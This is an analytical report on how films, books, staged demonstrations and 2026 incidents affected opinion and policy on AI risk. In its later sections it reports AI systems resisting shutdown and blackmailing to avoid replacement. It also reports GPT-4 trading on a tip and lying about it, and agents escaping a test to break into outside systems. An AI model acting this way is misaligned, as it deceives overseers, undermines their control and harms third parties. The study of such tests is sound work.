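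The films also made it easier for skeptics to dismiss warnings about AI. In March 2023, people in the White House briefing room laughed when a reporter asked the press secretary about a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had written that advanced AI would kill everyone on Earth. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that AI would develop consciousness "and try to eliminate humans like many movies."

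Cameron's plot is closer to the researchers' argument than this answer implies, because Skynet fights back when people try to switch it off. Many safety researchers expect that an advanced system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not reach the goal otherwise. They call this instrumental convergence, and only 21 percent of the experts Field surveyed knew the idea well or fairly well. But editors illustrate articles about AI with the metal skeleton, which researchers don't predict.

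Cameron has complained that he "warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen" (ABC News, *AI might be watching you*). At the time, few people took *The Terminator* as a warning. Chalk remembers it as "a really cool action flick" in *Terminator creator James Cameron says AI isn't going to take over Hollywood*. A frightened viewer in 1984 would have had no bill to support, because nobody was close to building such a system and nobody had proposed a rule for one. The films drew a great deal of attention, and their images have lasted more than 40 years, but no campaign formed around them. In September 2026, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) told listeners of NPR's *Cineplexity* that these old stories "feel more real than ever".

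### "Killer robots"

Researchers could test whether the films affect opinion on a real policy by studying views on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten people.

In a study published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in mind, and half answered afterward. Young and Carpenter report on the political science site Good Authority that this reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. The phrase "killer robots" did not increase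 opposition either. People who had seen many science-fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, but the reminder strengthened this opposition only among the most devoted fans.

Even that result may reflect who watches science fiction, because Young and Carpenter could randomize the order of the questions but not what people had watched over their lives. The study also predates chatbots, so its respondents knew AI mostly from films. Its main finding is that the films neither won support for a ban on these weapons nor account for the opposition to them. Carpenter concluded from earlier research that campaigners were channeling a fear that already existed, though the label did seem to affect press coverage.

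### Slaughterbots in Geneva

The best-known film made for that campaign is *Slaughterbots* (2017), which runs just under eight minutes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, made it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It opens with a product launch, where an executive shows off a drone that fits in his palm, recognizes faces and carries a few grams of explosive, enough to pierce a skull. News reports then show swarms of the drones killing US senators from one party and student activists at universities. Russell says at the end that the film shows what happens when engineers combine technologies that already exist.

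The institute released the film in November 2017, as government experts gathered in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN treaty on conventional arms. Campaigners screened it there, and it soon drew more than two million views online. In Kingdon's terms the timing was well planned, because the campaign had a proposal ready in the same week that an official body was meeting to consider the problem.

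Critics disputed the plot, as they do with most fiction of this kind. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that the story was unlikely because it assumed that governments would mass-produce such drones and lose them to terrorists, and that nobody would have developed a defense. Russell and three colleagues published a rebuttal. The two sides debated whether the scenario was realistic, which is easier for a government to discuss than whether to give up a weapon.

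The talks continued for years after the film's publicity faded. In 2019 the governments agreed on a list of non-binding guiding principles. The talks work by consensus, so any military power that wants the weapons can block a treaty, and in December 2021 a review conference ended without agreeing to negotiate one. Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. It passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, but such resolutions are not binding. By then both sides in Ukraine were using large numbers of small armed drones, which gave diplomats a much stronger reason to act than the six-year-old film did.

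Opposition to autonomous weapons did rise a little in Ipsos polls, from 56 percent of people in 23 countries in January 2017 to 61 percent in 26 countries in December 2018. The film came out between the two polls, but so did much other news, and the list of countries changed.

### AI 2027 and the vice president

*AI 2027*, published online on 3 April 2025, is a scenario told mostly month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he doubted that the company would act responsibly, and his co-authors included a professional forecaster and the blogger Scott Alexander. They developed the story partly by running about 25 tabletop exercises, and they attached long research papers on computing power, security and forecasts.

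*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, with each generation helping to build the next. China steals one of the models. By late 2027 the company's researchers suspect that their newest system is working toward goals of its own. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and a committee of company executives and officials has to decide whether to carry on. In one ending the committee continues because it fears losing to China, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other it slows down and regains control, although a very small group of people ends up with enormous power. The leak is a focusing event, but it leads to a slowdown in only one of the two endings.

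In an interview published seven weeks after the scenario, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he worried about the subject and had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, which is the argument that prevails in the scenario's bad ending.

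Vance's reading fits the pattern of the presidents who watched or read fiction, except that there is no account of him questioning an official afterward. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*. It included research on how to understand and control AI systems, but its main purpose was to speed up development, which was already the policy when Vance read the scenario. Like Bush with Crichton, Vance seems to have found support for a position he already held. Like *The Day After*, a story about a race with China can be used to support either side.

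Because its title includes a date, *AI 2027* can be proved wrong when that year passes, unlike a novel set in an unspecified future. The scenario presented 2027 as a plausible date, and some of its authors expected things to take longer even when it was published. Most people remember only the title, so a 2027 without the predicted events would let skeptics argue that the whole danger was exaggerated. The dates also help the warning, because readers can compare each month's predictions with the news. A video retelling by the careers charity 80,000 Hours drew several million views.

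### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Most of the book is argument, but the middle section is a story about an AI named Sable that escapes from its developer, gathers money and human helpers, and wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say the details are invented and only the ending is a prediction. They compare this to a chess game against a far stronger program, in which a spectator can't foresee the moves but knows who will win.

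Carson could point to real cases behind her invented town, but Yudkowsky and Soares had none for extinction, so their story depends entirely on the reasoning around it. Unlike Carson, they asked in simple terms for an international agreement to stop building more powerful AI. The book's website invited readers to promise to march in Washington if 100,000 people promised the same. This was a sensible answer to the problem of collective efficacy, because nobody would have to march alone.

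The best data on how people responded come from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees, who filled in a questionnaire both before and after the event.

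The first question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, because people chose among seven ranges and the middle person's choice moved from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent.

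| What people had heard about the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing.) The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The rise among newcomers is more convincing, though there were few newcomers, since most people who spend an evening on a book with this title have already heard its argument.

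Self-selection also explains the high starting point. Kestin and Soares compare their audience's 50 percent with a median of 5 percent among AI researchers who in 2023 answered a similar question that left out the assumption about companies. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Afterward, 96 percent agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent.

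Forty people filled in only the first questionnaire. If those who left early were the least persuaded, the true change was smaller than measured. The speaker was one of the study's two authors, and people who had just listened to him for an hour may have wanted to please him, even anonymously. Nobody contacted the audience again, and the climate studies suggest that some of the increase would have disappeared within a few months.

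### Two reading tests

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, and found little or no effect. To check that a single session could change people's views, they gave one group of paid American volunteers a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms, including a warning that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". After they removed people who failed a reading test, 97 readers remained in this group.

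These readers came to think that AI was worse for society, and they became less confident that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change, of about 147,000 for the first result and 37 for the second. Anything above 10 usually counts as strong. The second result is less secure than it looks, because the question about society was the same before and after the reading but the questions about testing were different, and everyone got them in the same order.

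The packet had much less effect on other opinions. The volunteers' views hardly changed on whether AI would replace human workers, or on how much blame a user or a developer deserves when AI does harm. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the danger in nearly all the films. So an hour or less of alarming reading can make people think worse of AI in general without making them clearly more afraid of losing control of it. The volunteers answered everything in one sitting, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted.

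Experts were harder to persuade. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. Each rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again. One text was by Russell, another was a 2000 warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a third came from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction.

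Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid scenario did no better than the magazine article. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", though Field doesn't report which text prompted this. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

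As in the experiments with personal scenarios, attitudes seem to move more on unfamiliar subjects. If that is right, AI warnings work best on people who have not thought about AI, and there are fewer of them each year as AI fills the news. None of these researchers tested *AI 2027*, the full book or a film.

### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in the United States on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, learned that he was going to be a father and set out to ask experts what kind of world his son would live in. According to ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc* (2026), he and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, interviewed more than 30 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Roher hears from the pessimists first, then the optimists, and ends up somewhere between them.

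The balance probably helped get the executives on camera, but it made the message harder to follow. *The New York Times* found the film often interesting but more confusing than clarifying, as summarized in LiFO's Greek news report *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*. The film does give frightened viewers something to do, since it ends with experts proposing five direct forms of action, according to Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review*. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit whose founders appear in the film, supports it with a web page, *The AI Doc*, where viewers can download a report on the laws the nonprofit wants and join what it calls the Human Movement.

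One of those founders, Tristan Harris, has described *The Day After* as his model. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, he recalled that the film had left Reagan "greatly depressed" and linked it to the missile treaty of 1987. The evidence for that link is weak. The better lesson is that about 100 million people watched the film on one night in 1983, after weeks of argument over it.

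The theatrical audience for *The AI Doc* was small by comparison. It opened in 786 theaters and took in $646,020 in its first weekend, or $822 per theater, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At about $11.50 a ticket, that is around 70 people per theater over three days. Receipts fell 61 percent the next weekend, and the two-week total was $1,271,825, or about 110,000 tickets. *An Inconvenient Truth* sold about 30 times as many. Gore's audience bought extra carbon offsets once for every 500 tickets. If viewers of *The AI Doc* had acted at the same rate, about 220 people nationwide would have done so.

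Streaming could change this. The film moved to Peacock and then, by mid-September, to Netflix, where Harris's earlier documentary on social media, *The Social Dilemma*, reportedly reached 100 million people. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people "can now see" the film, but that figure counts people with access, not viewers. People also stream a film on different nights, so there is no shared broadcast to argue about the next morning.

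No researcher appears to have published a survey of the film's viewers, and the campaign has not reported how many of them joined anything. Its organizers know that viewers' interest may fade. The podcast host Liron Shapira told Harris and one of the producers that people often agree with discussions like theirs and leave with something to think about, "and it kind of dissipates."

### Marches and membership

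Groups that want to pause the development of advanced AI are small and recent. The best known, PauseAI, started in the Netherlands in 2023. These groups don't seem to publish regular membership figures, as CND did at its conferences, so outsiders can't check whether people joined after a particular release. Protests provide a little more evidence, though most crowd counts come from organizers and reporters.

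| Work | Survey of its own audience | Protest in the following months |
|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots*, November 2017 | None | No sizable march |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | None | A few dozen people outside Google DeepMind in London, June 2025 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | 89 people at one talk | A few hundred people in London, February 2026 |
| *The AI Doc*, March 2026 | None | No count that separates its viewers from other protesters |

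The crowds grew, but there are better explanations than the releases. PauseAI called the June 2025 protest over its accusation that Google had broken a promise by launching a model before publishing its safety report. That gave people a specific grievance and someone to blame, which a story about 2027 does not. Hunger strikers began sitting outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Even the London march of February 2026, among the largest anti-AI protests up to then, was roughly a thousandth of the size of the 1983 Dutch march against cruise missiles.

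In October 2025, five weeks after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 100,000 people signed. The book may have helped by putting the idea in the news, but the institute also had its own mailing lists and famous supporters, and signing took less than a minute.

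## Staged demonstrations of AI misuse and misbehavior

The AI in *AI 2027* is invented, so a skeptical reader can refuse to believe in it. A staged demonstration uses a real system, so skeptics have to argue about the setting instead, which is the only part the organizers arrange. They might invent a company for the AI to work in or choose whose voice it will copy.

The strength of that argument depends on what the demonstration is meant to prove. If someone clones a senator's voice in public, one success is enough to show that voice cloning works. But it is unsurprising that an AI system can write a blackmail threat, so when one sends a threat in a test, people want to know whether it would do so in ordinary use. A test designed to produce the threat can't show how often that would happen.

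### Cyberattacks in rehearsal

Security officials had staged computer disasters for nearly thirty years before anyone staged an AI disaster. The RAND Corporation named a series of exercises on the spread of nuclear weapons after ABC's film *The Day After*, and Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) described them for the Air Force in *"The Day After..." Study*. Roger Molander had earlier founded Ground Zero, one of the antinuclear groups that organized around the film.

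He and two colleagues then adapted the method to computers. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs between January and June 1995, though their short brief, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, gives the number as three. The players included senior security officials and, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996), executives from telephone and computer companies. In the scenario, set in 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while vital computer and telephone systems fail in the United States. No real computers were attacked, so the exercise was fiction with players, like Dark Winter. The players wanted a proper assessment of the risk and someone in the White House to take charge. The researchers noticed that people took the threat more seriously the longer they debated it, but found no consensus on how grave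 it was.

In July 1996 President Clinton created a commission on protecting critical infrastructure, according to Federal Times' *the wake up call* (2016). RAND's exercise may have helped bring this about, but the working group that proposed the commission grew out of a counterterrorism directive Clinton signed two months after the Oklahoma City bombing. The commission then ran its own war games, partly to win over executives who feared regulation, Washington Technology (1997) reported. In May 1998 Clinton appointed a national coordinator, much as RAND's players had wanted, but he kept private companies' cooperation voluntary.

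Eligible Receiver, a Pentagon exercise in June 1997, was much closer to a demonstration. Hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) attacked real military networks with tools they found on the internet. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1998) recorded that the hackers "proved that they could deny our military the ability to deploy forces". Eighteen months later the Pentagon set up its first joint command to defend its networks. By then it had also suffered a real intrusion, in February 1998, which investigators traced to teenagers.

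In a March 2007 test called Aurora, researchers at a federal laboratory in Idaho used a cyberattack to wreck a large generator. Control Global's *aurora is real and still not being addressed* explains that many people had doubted that hackers could physically damage equipment, and complains that some still denied it after the test. CNN obtained video of the test that September and showed the machine shaking and smoking, but withheld some details at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. A former head of the department's cyber division cautioned in eWEEK that the reality was more complicated than the video suggested.

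ASIS International's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009) reports that the department began warning utility leaders in February 2007 but restricted the details, and that people in government and industry each questioned how fast the other was moving. According to SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*, more than three years passed before NERC, which oversees the North American grid, required its members to protect themselves. NERC got its power to impose binding rules from a 2005 law, which Congress passed after a real blackout cut off some 50 million people in August 2003.

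On 16 February 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, staged Cyber ShockWave, a simulated cyberattack in which former officials met in a mock White House Situation Room. Its sponsors included security companies. In the scenario, a malicious basketball app disabled millions of phones, and then power failed across the East. The players repeatedly found that the government had no clear legal authority to act. CNN broadcast an edited version that weekend. In June senators introduced a bill to give the president emergency powers over vital networks, but critics called it an "internet kill switch" and it never reached the Senate floor. Senators had been working on similar bills since 2009, so the broadcast can't be given much credit for this one.

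The Obama administration later tried the method on the Senate, holding a classified briefing on 7 March 2012 that simulated an attack on New York's electricity supply during a heat wave. It wanted to build support for a bill on security standards. On 2 August, after business groups had lobbied against the bill, it got 52 votes, eight short of the number needed to end debate. In November it got 51. The briefing may have helped keep some senators' support, but it didn't win enough votes to end debate.

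### A senator's cloned voice

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI by playing a recording of a voice that sounded like his, warning of what happens "when technology outpaces regulation". Blumenthal then said that software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches and that ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

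Blumenthal's demonstration took about a minute, and reporters could describe it in a sentence. That day's coverage also featured Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told the senators that the government should license the most powerful models. In September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that included licensing, which Congress never enacted. Blumenthal was already convinced when he played the recording, so the framework reflects his own views and isn't evidence that the recording influenced his colleagues.

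Eight months after the senator's demonstration, on 21 January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law against robocalls covered AI-generated voices. It acted within 18 days partly because it had opened an inquiry the previous November and already had a law it could use. Even so, it waited until someone had used a cloned voice on voters, though the senator had already shown how easy the deception was.

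### Insider trading at Bletchley

The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for deception, had prepared a demonstration with the government's AI taskforce. In it, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, played a trader at an imaginary firm, with no real money involved. Managers pressed it for better results, and an employee passed it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 acknowledged that trading on the tip was forbidden but did so anyway. When a manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it said it had not.

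The BBC reported that an AI bot could do insider trading and lie about it. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the BBC it was bad that the behavior existed but somewhat reassuring that his team had to search for a situation that produced it.

Government officials from 28 countries attended the summit, but most of its results can't have come from the demonstration. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and diplomats had negotiated the summit's declaration beforehand. The demonstration may have helped staff explain the institute's purpose.

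### Blackmail at an imaginary company

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a safety report. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to expose him. Anthropic said it had designed the test to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement.

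Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language report drawing on Axios, reported the blackmail alongside news that Anthropic had given the model its third risk level out of four and added safeguards. Anthropic had raised the level because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, though a reader would naturally connect the decision to the blackmail.

A month later Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat in 96 percent of runs, and models from OpenAI and xAI in about 80 percent. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to do such things cut its rate to 37 percent. When the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real, it made the threat in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 7 percent of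 those where it concluded that it was a test. Anthropic added that it knew of no such behavior in actual use.

Some lawmakers did act on the general problem. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing, including for loss of human control. Congress has not passed it. The same month, California enacted a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The drafters probably had tests like Anthropic's in mind, and they agreed with the critics that a staged case should not count as an incident.

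### Private showings

Some groups exist largely to show AI's dangers to people in government. CivAI, a California nonprofit, has built interactive demonstrations of fake images and of scam emails tailored to a particular person. Like Blumenthal's recording, these can show the viewer as the victim. Palisade Research, another California nonprofit, studies how AI systems can be misused or escape control, and presents its results to policymakers.

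In its best-known experiment, from May 2025, Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 a list of math problems and warned it that its computer would shut down before it finished. The model interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. The result spread quickly, helped by Elon Musk, who commented "Concerning". In October 2026 Axios reported that a proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a kill switch on advanced AI had support in both parties. Palisade's result is an obvious argument for such a switch, but there is no evidence that it prompted the bill.

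At a closed forum for senators in September 2023, Tristan Harris said that his team had stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 and obtained instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, replied that people could already find such instructions online. They disagreed about how much help the model gave beyond a search engine, which the demonstration had not measured.

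Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, gave perhaps the most influential demonstration after Anthropic hired his firm to test its chatbot. According to a 2024 Bloomberg report, he entered the White House grounds in spring 2023 with a box of test tubes and told officials that they held the unassembled ingredients of a possible pandemic, which a chatbot had helped him choose. Biden's order on AI that October directed agencies to study the technology's biological risks and set screening rules for buyers of synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts had wanted stricter screening for years, so Casagrande seems to have helped them roughly as *WarGames* helped the NSA.

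### The dispute over contrived settings

A test can mislead if its design produces the result. Critics of Palisade's experiment suspected that the model had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, and had prioritized the first. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in July 2025 by telling models plainly that the shutdown took priority, and the models stopped interfering. Palisade later reported that clearer instructions reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every model.

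*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), made a broader criticism the same month. It compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The researchers argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human motives into behavior that might have simpler causes. They wanted studies of scheming to use control conditions and clear hypotheses.

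The usual reply is that the alternative to staging a test is waiting for the harm. Car makers crash cars on purpose, and nobody dismisses the results because a driver would have braked. The Aurora test supports this reply. Its setting was as artificial as any, but its claim held up. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Engineers who run crash tests, however, have accident statistics, so they know which collisions to imitate. Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents that learn an engineer's secrets, so the 96 percent figure describes what happened in the scenario and does not predict how often it would happen in real use.

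The other complaint is that these demonstrations serve the companies. Calling a product dangerous also advertises its power, and strict rules may be easier for a rich firm to meet than for smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The headline of The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) described the two companies as warning "with an eye on Wall Street".

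This complaint is stronger against general warnings than against the blackmail study. A company would hardly want to tell customers that its office assistant might threaten them, and outsiders could rerun the scenario because Anthropic published its code. Apollo and Palisade don't sell models, though much of their money comes from donors who are already worried about AI. The complaint still matters politically where it is weak, because it gave an official who opposed regulation a reason to treat the evidence as lobbying, much as critics had dismissed ABC's film as propaganda.

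### Votes, bills and minds

No public record shows a legislator changing a vote on AI because of a demonstration, and nobody appears to have surveyed lawmakers before and after one, as researchers did with the audience at Soares's Harvard talk. The evidence is testimony from officials who say a demonstration impressed them, or from the people who staged it. Both groups have reasons to exaggerate, since a vivid story gives officials a neat explanation for a decision and nonprofits have to show donors results.

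The best testimony is the aide's recollection that President Biden had seen fake images and heard a cloned voice before he signed his 2023 order. Unlike *Mission: Impossible*, those demonstrations showed the danger addressed by the order's provisions on labeling AI-generated material.

Less dramatic exercises have left better records. In June 2024 federal officials ran a simulated attack on an AI system with companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In January 2025 the government's cybersecurity agency published a playbook for sharing information about such attacks, based partly on that exercise. The playbook was voluntary and changed no law, but it was something the participants had the power to produce.

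### The companies rehearse the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the backlash after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected it within six to 12 months. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and try to shut AI down, but would struggle because so much of the economy depends on building AI and anyone can already download capable models. OpenAI said that it works through many scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

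The executives knew that no regulation could pass at the time, but they were hurrying to educate members of Congress so that they could shape the laws politicians would turn to after the first disaster. This is almost exactly what Kingdon meant by advocates who lie in wait with their solutions. Unlike the oil companies, which had no time to prepare for the Exxon Valdez spill, the AI companies expect a disaster and are drafting the response in advance. If they are right about the timing, their proposal may be the most readily available when Congress is ready to act.

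Sean Lawson, a communication scholar who has long criticized alarm about cyberwar, answered five days later in *The Day After 2*. Lawson (2026) argues that the companies are replaying a script that cybersecurity officials have used for thirty years. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after a disaster unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. Reporters then treat the scenario as evidence because serious people are worried. Lawson traces the script from ABC's film through RAND's exercises to Eligible Receiver and Cyber ShockWave. He does not object to contingency planning, but he argues that a company's scenario can also be marketing, a useful story aimed at Congress, and that such stories often backfire.

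Lawson has a good example in RAND's Iranian scenario. The United States is now at war with Iran, and he judges cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far. In a companion post, *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) argues that alarm about technology in the late 1990s helped distract the government from Islamist terrorism, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI.

Parts of the record support him. The predicted digital catastrophe hasn't come, and the most ambitious cybersecurity bills failed even after officials simulated an attack for the senators who would vote on them. But he overstates the case when he says the script "failed", because it helped bring about a national coordinator and a military command. He also lists Eligible Receiver among the fictions, although its hackers broke into real networks. He claims that Reagan wrote in his diary that ABC's film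 had changed his views on nuclear war, but in that entry Reagan endorsed the policy he already had.

Thirty quiet years are also hard to interpret, because they could mean that the forecasts were wrong or that the defenses improved, and Lawson's history doesn't show which. AI companies have more evidence than RAND's players did, because by October 2026 their agents had already broken into real organizations without anyone intending it. None of those breaches resembled a national blackout. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in September that a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a security company's chief technology officer quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* called the idea "far-fetched".

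RAND has revived the "Day After" title for an exercise in which players acting as the president's top security advisers face a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of it. The scenario has no deadline, whereas the insiders who spoke to Axios gave one of October 2027.

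## Real AI incidents in 2026 compared with fiction and demonstrations

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test it was running, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had noticed for days. Reuters then reported that an agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into outside systems three times during tests. Nobody reported any deaths.

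These events fall between a demonstration and a disaster. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off, according to Branch (2026) in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. The test was as artificial as the imaginary company in Anthropic's blackmail study, but the companies the agents broke into were real and had not agreed to take part. Unlike the fictional victims in Kansas City in ABC's *The Day After*, they could also ask for information and help. In *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026), Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asks OpenAI for its complete records of the attack and for $100 million in computing resources to improve his users' defenses.

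### Attention

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 percent of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. *The AI Doc* sold cinema tickets to about one American in 3,000 in its first two weeks, and even *The Day After* reached only two in five.

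People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and the pollsters asked about the companies' September appeals, not the break-ins. So the figure shows that the danger of AI had become a major news story, but it doesn't measure how many people had heard of Hugging Face.

### Concern

The poll that the Pew Research Center published in August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), doesn't measure reactions to the break-ins, because its 3,488 respondents answered between 22 and 28 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. It asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The poll is useful as a baseline, along with questions that other pollsters asked both before and after July.

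| Opinion | 2023 to 2025 | 2026, before the break-ins | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% (2023) | 52% (June) | |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) | 53% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | | 44% |

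Only the Quinnipiac question was asked both shortly before and shortly after the break-ins, and the answers barely changed. The 11-point rise that Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* came in the year before the break-ins. *Time*'s polls showed the same pattern in 1983, when worry about nuclear war rose over the summer and hardly changed after ABC's film. A question about daily life may also be a poor test, because few people's days changed when agents broke into a technology company.

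In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. With samples of this size, a 3-point rise could be chance.

For a Politico poll, the firm Public First questioned 2,100 adults from 13 to 15 September, according to Kommersant's Russian-language report *Politico*. Seventeen percent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a considerable risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds these groups together to get 63 percent. Without the people who chose "moderate", the share is 37 percent.

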